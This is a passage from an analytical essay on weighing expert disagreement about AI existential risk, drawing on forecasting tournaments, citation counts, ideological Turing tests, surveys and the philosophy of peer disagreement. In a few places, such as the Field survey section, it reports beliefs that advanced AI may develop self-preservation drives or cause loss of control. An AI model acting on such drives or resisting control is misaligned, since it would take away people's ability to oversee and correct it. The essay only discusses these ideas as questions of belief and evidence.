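These results apply to comparisons among established academics. They count against trusting one professor over another because she has more citations. They give no reason to think that a Turing laureate is no better than a random member of the public at judging AI. The 208 experts all knew a good deal about behavioural research, so comparing them can't show much about whether such knowledge improves judgment.

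Even a real connection would be worth little if it were weak. Suppose the logarithm of citations has a correlation of *r* with accuracy, and that both follow a bell curve. Then the more cited of two randomly chosen researchers is the better judge with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.1, the probability is 53%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. If one researcher is three standard deviations above the other in citations, roughly the gap between a star and a beginner, the probability rises only to 58% and the ratio to 1.4.

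DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. This could be a reason to average the views of all published researchers instead of relying on the famous ones, but the result can depend on which average is used. On the first question in the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2%, which is in the concerned camp's range, while the median was 5%, which is in neither camp's range. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that most researchers share.

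### Which papers to count

Anyone can count papers without having an opinion about AI risk, but it is harder to choose neutrally which papers to count. LeCun and Paul Christiano, for example, hold opposing views of the risk. In September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If all machine learning papers count, LeCun ranks far higher, because the convolutional networks he developed became a standard way for computers to recognise images. If only papers on alignment count, Christiano ranks higher, since he has spent much of his career on the problem and LeCun has published very little on it.

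Each side can defend a way of counting publications that favours its own expert. Someone concerned about AI risk will say that alignment papers are about the disputed question, whereas building a good image classifier shows no insight into what a much more capable system would do. A sceptic will reply that many alignment papers analyse dangers nobody has shown to be real, so a long list of them is no more a qualification than a long list of papers on astrology. Each argument is reasonable if you already accept the view of AI behind it, but Independence requires you to set that reasoning aside.

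Both men would rank lower on lists of papers from other fields. A list of papers on forecasting would favour psychologists such as Tetlock, and one on the history of technology would favour scholars who have never trained a model. The historians will seem more relevant to people who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies than to people who think it has no precedent.

Even the boundary between the first two lists is unclear. Christiano pursued training from human feedback as a safety method, but AI companies adopted it because it improved their products, so his papers on it could go on either list. LeCun has a reason to think the method relevant. In Seoul he offered reassurance that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and training from human feedback is one of the main ways to do that.

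One way to limit the problem is to use several counts and trust only comparisons that come out the same under all of them. Bengio outranks LeCun both on total citations and on AI risk, where his publications include a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks. His higher rank therefore doesn't depend on which list is used. But citations seem to predict accuracy only weakly, so this is only a slight reason to prefer Bengio's judgement to LeCun's.

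### Unpublished work

A publication record is weaker evidence of competence for people at AI companies, because much of what they know is never published. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. Amodei's 2017 document on scaling was internal, so anyone who judged him by his publications in 2019 would have missed his best prediction. A researcher who joins such a company may stop publishing while learning more about advanced AI than ever before.

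The surveys have the same gap. Grace and colleagues invited only people who had published in 2022, so the 5% median for industry leaves out employees who had stopped publishing or never started. Those employees may be more worried. Coxon said that people at OpenAI and Anthropic "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But both companies have attracted people who were already worried when they joined.

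Insiders sometimes suggest that outsiders would agree with them if they could see the unpublished results. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and a sceptical insider could make the same claim about unpublished evidence that AI is safe. Until someone publishes the results or lets an independent evaluator examine them, an insider's job title shows that he has had access to them, but not that he has interpreted them correctly.

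## Does stating the other side's view accurately show competence?

If you can state an opponent's view accurately, you have understood it, but you may still be wrong to reject it. This test of competence is about as independent as a forecasting record, because opponents judge the summaries and nobody has to decide first how dangerous AI is. But it probably doesn't favour either camp. In experiments on other divisive subjects, the two sides passed similar tests about equally often. When members of the two AI camps summarised each other's arguments in 2023, both did it well and still disagreed.

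### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post for Econlib (2011). In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a human judge can't reliably tell it from a person. Caplan replaced the computer with someone pretending to hold a political view. He was answering Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and pointed out that people could test it.

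In Caplan's version, he joins five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers question all six for an hour, then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman does the same among five libertarians, judged by libertarian readers, and whoever fools more voters wins. Caplan offered to bet on himself, arguing that anyone who earns a doctorate at a leading university has to learn Krugman's worldview, but Krugman would have to learn Caplan's in his spare time.

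The judges have to hold the view the impostor is imitating. One commenter suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. The judges also mustn't know who the impostor is. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt without this safeguard. A libertarian blogger wrote out liberal arguments, and more readers thought the attempt failed than thought it succeeded, partly because they already knew the writer was a libertarian and were on their guard. The blogger also blamed a lack of aggressive rhetoric, which has more to do with tone than with understanding.

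Caplan adds that the people compared must be similar. It would be unfair to compare a liberal professor with a conservative entertainer, or to expect an economist to explain a philosopher's theory. It would be just as unfair to compare a Turing Award winner who is worried about AI risk with a sceptical podcaster.

One session gives only weak evidence, even of understanding. Suppose the voters reach a single verdict on which of six people is the impostor, and the other five are real believers. If the imitation is perfect, the voters can only guess, so the impostor escapes 83% of the time. If a mediocre impostor escapes 50% of the time, a single escape is only about 1.7 times as likely with a perfect imitation as with a mediocre one.

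Caplan called the ability to pass an ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". The test became popular enough in some circles to attract a rebuttal, Noahpinion's *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014).

### Experiments on other subjects

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment with 600 writers, 100 from each side of the disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined talking to someone on their own side and wrote down three reasons that person might give for their position, then did the same for someone on the other side.

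To avoid giving away which side the writer was on, the researchers put every reason into the first person and removed insults. Another 1,200 people, again divided equally between the sides, rated how strongly they agreed with each reason on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing the writer's side. For non-vegans posing as vegans, the pass mark was the average rating that vegans gave to reasons by real vegans, rounded to the nearest whole number. An imitation passed if it scored at least as high. The researchers set the other pass marks in the same way.

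| Writers | Posing as | Average rating of real reasons | Average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
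| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

Neither side did better than its opponents on any of the three topics. The equal scores on veganism overstate how well the vegans did, though. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, so the pass mark for imitating them was only 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"), while non-vegans posing as vegans needed a 6 ("agree"). When the researchers required at least a 6 from everyone, 71% of the non-vegans' imitations still passed but only 32% of the vegans' did. A similar test on AI risk would need real members of each camp to take it alongside the imitators, because otherwise a divided camp would be harder to imitate than a united one.

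The researchers expected practice to help, but it didn't. People who often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents (in most months or more) were no more likely to pass. On vaccines, those who debated most did, if anything, slightly worse. Brand and colleagues suggest that some people who spend a lot of time on a subject may become more isolated from the other side. So someone who has argued about AI risk for twenty years may not be able to describe the opposing view.

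People who passed also thought better of their opponents, but the difference was usually small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, against 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the stricter standard rejected the idea that the other side was immoral, against 44% of those who failed, but non-vegans found that standard much easier to meet than vegans did. With the pass marks in the table, the figures were 58% and 56%. The study can't show whether understanding opponents makes people kinder or whether kind people try harder to understand.

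Experimental History's American study, *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, asked readers to say which writers were faking their party. First, 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party the researchers had picked at random, so about half had to lie. The researchers promised a bonus to writers who convinced most of their readers. Another 746 people then judged 16 statements each and could earn up to $4 for correct answers.

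Readers did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party. Their main mistake was accepting too many statements as genuine. Strong partisans wrote and judged as well as moderates, and having friends or family in the other party made little difference. Writers couldn't predict how convincing their own statements would be, and more confident readers were no more accurate.

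Either the two parties understand each other very well or the test was too easy. A statistical model based on wording classified the statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. Most Americans know roughly what each party thinks about abortion and immigration, and writing a 100-word statement doesn't require much more than that. If nearly everyone can pass, passing doesn't show that any particular person is competent.

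Other subjects may be harder. Experimental History mentions an experiment by Mike Yeomans in which people were not good at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health reform. AI risk may be more like health reform than party politics, because most people rarely hear the detailed arguments for either side.

### What the AI camps knew about each other's arguments

Nobody appears to have run a blind test of this kind on the two AI camps. The closest is the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants. Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results had suspected that the participants failed to persuade each other because they didn't understand each other. The writer Scott Alexander thought many participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought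 recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the collaboration partly to test this explanation. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. In a final survey, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The table lists the main arguments each group gave for its own position and shows whether the other group also listed them when describing that position.

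| Argument | Listed by the other group? |
|---|---|
| **Sceptics' case for low risk** | |
| Many separate things would have to go wrong | Yes |
| Killing everyone is very hard | Yes |
| The case for high risk is mostly theoretical | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control dangerous AI | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm people on a large scale | Partly |
| 2100 is too soon | Partly |
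| **Concerned group's case for high risk** | |
| Avoiding extinction would require many things to go right | No |
| The past is a poor guide to such a new technology | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Yes |
| AI systems with different aims will seek the same means, such as resources | Yes |
| Making AI pursue human aims is a hard problem | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes |

Both groups stated the other side's view well. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, even seems to have written in character, attacking the sceptics for their "smug dismissiveness". But concerned participants mentioned doubts about rapid growth without listing timing as a main argument for low risk, even though timing was one of the largest differences between the groups.

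The sceptics also credited the concerned group with an argument that its members rarely gave, that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might find this the best reason to worry about AI, but someone who puts it at 20% needs the argument less, because they don't think the danger is unlikely. Some sceptics may have described the version of the concerned view that they could most easily accept, instead of the one their opponents held.

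This was a much easier test than Caplan's. The participants had just spent weeks discussing these arguments, and they wrote only a few lines on each. The researchers themselves judged that the summaries matched, and they knew which group had written each one. They did not ask participants whether the other group understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

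Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. They accept that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it might take longer to reach. Their conclusion still seems right for the basic arguments, because by the end each group knew most of the other's case but the two groups' estimates were still far apart.

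The researchers could turn the survey answers into a proper test with little extra work. They could remove the names, mix the sceptics' statements of their own case with the concerned group's versions of it, and ask sceptics from outside the project which ones sceptics had written. They could then do the same with the case for high risk.

### Guessing other people's estimates

Someone can know an opponent's arguments without knowing how much they persuade people. In the 2022 tournament, participants had to give their own forecasts and predict other people's. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts of it. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

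This could happen even if concerned people rely on their own opinions no more than sceptics do, so it doesn't necessarily show that concerned people are out of touch. People who assume that others are somewhat like themselves guess too close to their own forecast, and when the median is low, a forecast can be much further above it than below it. Suppose the true median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses a figure halfway between that and their own forecast. Someone at 20% will guess 10.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points too high. Someone at 0.1% will guess 0.55%, which is less than half a point too low.

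Knowing the other forecasters probably mattered as well. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what other superforecasters would say, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known each other's habits.

The organisers rewarded these predictions because they couldn't yet score forecasts about the distant future. But in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal written before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called such scores imperfect proxies for accuracy and wanted people to trust them only where they had proved useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

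The tournament doesn't yet meet that standard for AI risk. Participants who gave lower risk estimates tended to be better at predicting other people's forecasts, but they were not measurably more accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions could easily have failed to detect a weak relationship between risk estimates and accuracy.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Concerned people sometimes say that sceptics reject the case for AI risk because they have never studied it. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives this some support. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents said how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. For some of these ideas, the table shows the percentage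 of respondents who had at most heard of the idea.

| Idea | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: AI systems with different aims seeking the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
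| Logistic regression: a standard statistical method | 2% |
| Markov random fields: a way of modelling many related quantities | 41% |

The respondents least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with safety ideas. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

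The choice of respondents may explain much of it. About 9% were AI safety researchers, which means ten people at most, and most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, while everyone else gave it about 3.3. Suppose the safety researchers also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others did, and that these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 across the whole sample. Both figures are guesses. Then, even if familiarity made no difference at all among the other 91%, the overall correlation would be about

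0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.17

(The 1.19 is the standard deviation of answers about whether the risks are overstated.) Most of the −0.23 could therefore come from a few people who had chosen to work on AI safety. Field also warns that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

Even if the correlation holds for other researchers, it doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried. Worried people may read more about safety, or friends may have introduced them to both the fear and the vocabulary. In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. People's opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading is far less than years of study,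 but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks on the arguments, and their estimates barely changed either.

Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea behind it. Although 63% of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least about 14% must therefore have accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term. Someone else might know the term from a headline but misunderstand the argument.

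The survey had no equivalent test of whether concerned people know the sceptics' arguments. The machine learning questions don't test this, because someone can understand logistic regression without having heard why sceptics expect a long tail of tasks to need people. A fair version would ask both camps to explain both that argument and instrumental convergence. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest, so a sceptic could use the same survey to question their competence. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is probably true of some researchers who have never looked into the subject, but it may not be true of a sceptic who has.

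### What a pass or a failure shows

The test is most useful for answering the charge that someone hasn't understood the argument. The charge is circular if the only evidence for it is that the person rejects the argument. Suppose a sceptic writes the case that a capable AI system would resist being switched off, and concerned readers can't tell it from a case written by someone on their own side. They can still think the sceptic is wrong, but they should stop saying that the sceptic doesn't understand. Someone in the concerned camp can use the same test to answer the charge that they have never listened to sceptics.

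Passing the test doesn't show that someone has weighed the arguments correctly. An atheist who grew up in a religious family and a believer who used to be an atheist may each be able to pass as the other, but they can't both be right about whether God exists. In the same way, a former sceptic who now fears AI and a former worrier who is now less worried could both pass easily, and the test can't show which of them was right to change their mind.

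The test may not reward the best arguments. Brand and colleagues wanted to know whether writers were aware of the range of reasons people really have, so they asked for reasons that people on the other side might give rather than good ones. Someone who knows the familiar slogans can do well. A writer who has found the strongest argument for the other side may do badly if few people on that side have heard of it.

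Caplan thinks the test can also provide evidence about whether a view is true. He says a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it nearly always leads people to accept it, as he believes happens with free trade. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants could each explain most of the other side's case but still rejected it. Caplan's rule therefore counts against both positions and gives neither camp an advantage.

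A failure is harder to interpret, because the person may be ignorant of the other side's view, but may also have written in the wrong tone or been judged by people who disagree among themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are both very worried about AI, yet each might reject a summary of the other's reasons. People who fail can also be right. One commenter on Caplan's post argued that if someone shows you a proof that one equals five, you can know it's wrong without finding the mistake. But this works only if you have a check as reliable as arithmetic, and neither camp has one for AI risk.

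Still, if most people pass, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of good judges of AI risk would pass a test and 75% of poor judges would. A pass would then favour good judgement by a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (90/75), and a failure would favour poor judgement by 2.5 (25/10). Nobody knows the real percentages, because neither experiment checked whether people who passed were more accurate about anything else. Researchers could start to find out by giving the test to forecasters whose predictions about AI they are already scoring.

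### Answers written by AI

The American researchers collected their statements in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Anyone can now get a model to write a competent version of the sceptical or the concerned case in seconds, so an unsupervised written test no longer shows much about the person who hands it in.

Suppose that 90% of people who understand the other side's view would pass a test of stating it accurately, and 40% of those who don't understand it would pass too. People who understand the view are then 2.25 times as likely to pass as people who don't. If half of the second group let an AI model write their answers, and those answers pass 90% of the time, the group's pass rate rises to 65% and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If all of them do it, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of understanding.

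In Caplan's chat room, a candidate can cheat by copying the judges' questions into another window. Questioning people aloud and in person would prevent this, but judges would recognise anyone famous and be on their guard, as the libertarian blogger's readers were. It would be better to put the candidate and several real believers in a supervised room without internet access, where they type their answers and the judges see only the text. The judges should ask follow-up questions, since someone who has memorised a good summary may not know how a believer would answer an unexpected objection.

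Using AI as the judge would raise another problem. In May 2024, the American researchers tested GPT-4 on 48 of their statements, and it classified even more of the fakes as genuine than people did. Newer models may well be better, and the researchers have since trained a language model that improved on their earlier 70%. But a program can identify an impostor from small habits of wording that have nothing to do with the argument, so being caught by one would be poor evidence that a person had misunderstood the other side.

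The organisers of the 2023 collaboration moderated and recorded about 35 hour-long video calls, in which people from the two camps had to summarise each other's views on the spot. If the participants agreed, judges from each camp could score transcripts of those summaries without knowing who was speaking.

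## What follows when the markers conflict or fail to separate the camps?

If the markers conflict or favour neither camp, neither camp can use them to dismiss the other. The two camps still may not be peers, because two people with matching records can differ greatly in how well they judge the risk of catastrophe, without anyone knowing which of them is better. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position should move towards each other's estimates or may keep their own.

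### Combining markers

Suppose Nadia puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at 20%, and Tom puts it at 0.1%. You start with even odds on which of them is the better judge, and then find that three markers favour Nadia, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the markers are statistically separate, you can multiply the ratios:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

The probability that Nadia is the better judge is then 77%. But if the three markers only repeat one another, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the probability is 60%.

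Records on benchmarks and on scaling overlap a lot, since AI test scores rose after 2020 largely because developers trained larger models with more data and computing power. Someone who believed in 2020 that this would work had a reason to forecast high scores two years later, so a single opinion could count in their favor twice. Expecting scaling to stall was a reason to forecast low scores, and could likewise count against a person twice.

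A second marker adds less evidence the more predictable it is from the first. If Nadia believed in scaling early, she would probably have forecast high test scores whether or not she is a good judge of catastrophe. A correct forecast that didn't follow from her belief in scaling would be stronger evidence of her judgment. The AI Digest respondents, for example, forecast test scores well but revenue badly, so forecasting revenue seems to take some additional skill.

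Suppose only one of the two people expected fast AI progress, and whoever expected it is the better judge of catastrophe 60% of the time. A benchmark record and a scaling record each point to that person 90% of the time. Either record alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1.38. Together they have a ratio of 1.48, rather than the 1.91 given by multiplying, and adding more markers of this kind could not raise it above 1.5.

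Overlap can also change the result when markers conflict, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Markers, each with a ratio of 1.5 | Combined ratio | Chance that Nadia is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three for Nadia, all separate | 3.4 | 77% |
| Three for Nadia, two of which repeat each other | 2.25 | 69% |
| Three for Nadia, all repeating one another | 1.5 | 60% |
| Two for Nadia and one for Tom, all separate | 1.5 | 60% |
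| Two for Nadia that repeat each other, and a separate one for Tom | 1 | 50% |

Usually nobody knows how far the markers overlap. If you start out thinking that three markers are as likely to be separate as to repeat one another, and all three favour the same person, the answer is about 64%. That is closer to the 60% for repeated markers than to the 77% for separate ones, because repeated markers always agree, while three separate markers of this strength would all favour the same person only 28% of the time. Seeing all three agree therefore raises the chance that they repeat one another from 50% to 78%.

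Markers may also conflict because they measure different skills. King imagines one person who is better at logic and another who is better at reading instruments, and points out that they may be equally reliable overall. Chaturvedi and Kashyap's *Conciliation without Command* uses a related distinction of Christensen's. The opinions of accuracy-peers are equally good signs of what is true, while those of rationality-peers are equally good signs of sound reasoning. Nadia and Tom could be rationality-peers without being accuracy-peers, and accuracy matters more for deciding whose estimate to trust.

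### Choosing markers to suit a conclusion

Each camp can make a respectable and accurate list of markers in its own favour. A concerned person can cite Amodei's early bet on scaling, two of the three Turing laureates, and the AI experts who gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to advances that later happened. A sceptic can cite the superforecasters' records in earlier tournaments and the finding that people with lower risk estimates were better at predicting other participants' forecasts.

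Such lists are easy to make even when the markers are worthless. Suppose there are ten markers, all unrelated to skill at judging catastrophe, and each is equally likely to favour either camp. In 89% of cases, both camps will find at least three in their favour. If each camp starts from even odds and treats its three markers as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it will calculate a 77% chance that its own side judges better.

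Employers can do something similar. *Constructed Criteria* reports three studies in which participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs stereotyped as male or female. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

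Before seeing the results, the two camps could write down which markers they will count, how much weight each will get and how far the markers overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel offers a good opportunity to do this, because nobody has yet published its members' accuracy grouped by their views on extinction. If both camps fixed the weights now, neither could later dismiss an unwelcome result.

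This would work less well for the older markers. Participants in the hiring studies could choose criteria without knowing whom the criteria would favour, but anyone who now decides that superforecasters deserve triple weight already knows which camp will benefit.

Fixing the weights early doesn't make them correct. How much weight people honestly give to technical skill depends on where they think the danger lies, so their choices may still favour their own camp. The camps could at least calculate the result under both sets of weights. If the same person ranked higher under both, the disagreement about weights wouldn't matter for that comparison.

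### Matching markers

Suppose that Nadia and Tom match on every marker. Their forecasting records are equally good, they took scaling seriously equally early, they have similar scientific standing, and each can state the other's case. This is some evidence that they are peers on AI risk, but not much if the markers are only weakly relevant.

Suppose a marker has a correlation of *r* with skill at judging catastrophe, and both follow a bell curve. The typical gap in skill between two people with the same score is then

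typical gap between any two people × √(1 − r²)

If a marker has a correlation of 0.2 with good judgment, matching scores reduce the typical gap in judgment between two people by only 2%. If all four markers together had a correlation of 0.4, the reduction would be about 8%. One of the two people could still be a far better judge than the other, and you wouldn't know which. The diners who disagree about the bill are in a much better position, because they have a long record of past bills.

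So Nadia may lack a good reason to think Tom is her peer, but that doesn't give her a good reason to think he isn't. If she learned that he had taken his 0.1% from a horoscope, she would have a reason to rank him below her. If she learns only that the available evidence is weak, she has no more reason to rank him below her than above her.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, gives the example of a leak in her office ceiling. She thinks ice is causing it, and someone she knows almost nothing about disagrees. This person might be a Californian who has never seen snow, or someone from Wisconsin who knows more about ice than she does. Vavova says she can't compare her reliability with this person's at all, and she doesn't conclude that she is better placed.

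One might object that if Nadia doesn't know who is better, she should treat the odds as even and give Tom's estimate the same weight as her own. An onlooker who needs a number and has no opinion about AI could reasonably weight the two estimates equally. But even odds based on ignorance are easier to shift than even odds based on a long record. One more result would hardly change the comparison if Nadia and Tom had each answered 200 relevant questions equally well, but it could change it a lot if they had answered none. Vavova would also deny that Nadia's ignorance gives her any odds at all, and the philosophical dispute about defaults starts there.

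### Elga's abortion case

Christensen discusses a 2007 argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, who holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Critics worry that this would require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial subject, since most of us know intelligent, well-informed people who disagree with us about politics and morality. Elga replies that we rarely count such people as peers on those subjects.

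His example is about Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it if they disagree. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight.

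One could object that Ann is taking her other moral views for granted, and that perhaps she should treat the whole group of questions as one large dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga answers that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is. You can set aside what you have read in the tabloids and still say what you think of the singer Jennifer Lopez, but you can't if you set aside your beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on those.

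Ann may still know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism. Elga thinks this doesn't help, because Ann's opinion about which abilities make someone a good judge of ethics is part of the moral outlook she has set aside. The same problem affects the markers for AI risk. Nadia and Tom can agree that Tom forecasts test scores well, but their views of AI may lead them to disagree about whether that skill helps anyone foresee a catastrophe.

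If Nadia and Tom are like Ann and Beth, Elga's view allows Nadia to stay at 20% and Tom at 0.1%, even though their markers match. The drawback is that people will defer mostly to those who already agree with them on related questions. Elga accepts this, but says that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind.

However, Elga also says that people who share much of their outlook and disagree only about one question and a few closely linked ones may well be peers who must give each other's views significant weight. The AI camps seem closer to this case. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups nearly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100 and were not far apart on very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. They disagreed sharply about economic growth and how soon AI would displace humans, but they had far more in common than Ann and Beth. Elga's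 argument therefore probably can't justify both camps in ignoring each other completely.

### When independent evidence is thin

Christensen doubts that Ann would be left with no opinion of Beth's reliability, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He also thinks the pressure to revise a belief should weaken gradually as two people disagree about more and more. It is hard to see how Elga could explain this, since on his account there either is or isn't a fact about what Ann thinks of Beth.

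Christensen compares two rules. The first requires you to move towards another person's opinion unless you have good independent reason to think you are better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly. The second requires you to move only as far as you have good independent reason to think the other person is equally well placed. He prefers the second because the first would make you give up most of your beliefs whenever a conspiracy theorist disputed nearly all of them.

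Vavova defends the same choice. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One shares all your other moral views, one rejects many of them, and one is a homicidal sociopath who rejects every one. The first person's disagreement should worry you most, because you have the most common ground on which to judge her reliable. You have no common ground with the sociopath, at least on moral questions, so conciliationism doesn't require you to revise your moral views, though this doesn't show that you are the better judge.

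Nadia and Tom share enough ground for Christensen's preferred rule to apply. Their markers match but are only weakly relevant, so they have a modest reason to think they are equally well placed, and each should move a modest distance towards the other's estimate. Neither Christensen nor Vavova says how far. If each gave the other's estimate 10% of the weight and averaged the probabilities, Nadia would go from 20% to 18% and Tom from 0.1% to 2.1%. If they averaged the logarithms of their odds instead, Nadia would fall to 12.6% and Tom would rise only to 0.17%. Tom would leave the sceptical camp only under the first method, so the rule leaves a large practical question open.

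Christensen gives a further reason for not always averaging. Suppose you feel almost certain of something but lower your confidence to 92% because you know you sometimes make mistakes. You then learn that a peer has reached 91%, presumably in much the same way. Averaging would make you slightly less confident, but her answer is a sign that you didn't make a mistake, so you should end up above 92%. Similarly, two sceptics who had separately raised their estimates to 0.1% and 0.2% out of caution might both be justified in going below 0.1% after learning each other's estimates. They would have less reason to do so if both had taken their views from the same source.

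Christensen uses almanacs to show when Nadia could reasonably dismiss Tom because they disagree about so many things. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, the other 1% are right only 1% of the time, and you have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact, the chance that yours is right about that fact falls from 98% to about 60%, assuming each entry is simply true or false and the almanacs make their mistakes independently. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on 17 unrelated facts in a row, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can go back to trusting yours.

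This argument doesn't help Nadia much. Tom's views on economic growth, robots and how soon AI could displace humans may come from one belief about how slowly the world changes, so they may not be 17 separate disagreements. His forecasting record is as good as hers, which would be surprising if he were a hopeless judge. He could also use the same argument against her.

Nadia and Tom may also each favour their own view slightly because, as Christensen points out, you can be surer of your own sincerity and clear-headedness than of anyone else's. This hardly matters in the restaurant case, because few people lie about a bill. It may matter a little more for AI, where people on both sides suspect their opponents of exaggerating the danger or playing it down for money. But this reason applies to both Nadia and Tom, so it doesn't help an onlooker choose between them.

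### Should people assume that others are peers?

King shows why relaxing the definition of a peer doesn't solve the problem. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, have the same evidence, except that Holmes also has a clue that proves the defendant is guilty. By a loose definition they are peers, yet Holmes can reasonably stay confident when Mason disagrees. An AI company employee with an unpublished result could be in Holmes's position, but only if the result really is decisive.

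Since King thinks known peers are rare, he suggests a principle that doesn't mention them. Under this principle, your belief isn't rational if you know that someone denies it and have no reason to think yourself more likely to be correct. He finds this plausible but leaves several questions open, including how often people are in that position and whether such a reason has to be independent of the dispute.

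If a reason to think oneself the better judge must be independent, the principle applies to Nadia and Tom. Neither has such a reason, so neither can rationally hold on to their view. King writes about belief and disbelief rather than probabilities, and suspending judgement wouldn't mean putting the risk at 50%. The nearest equivalent is probably for Nadia to stop asserting that the risk is at least 10%, and for Tom to stop asserting that it is at most 1%. They could then treat every estimate from 0.1% to 20% as a serious possibility.

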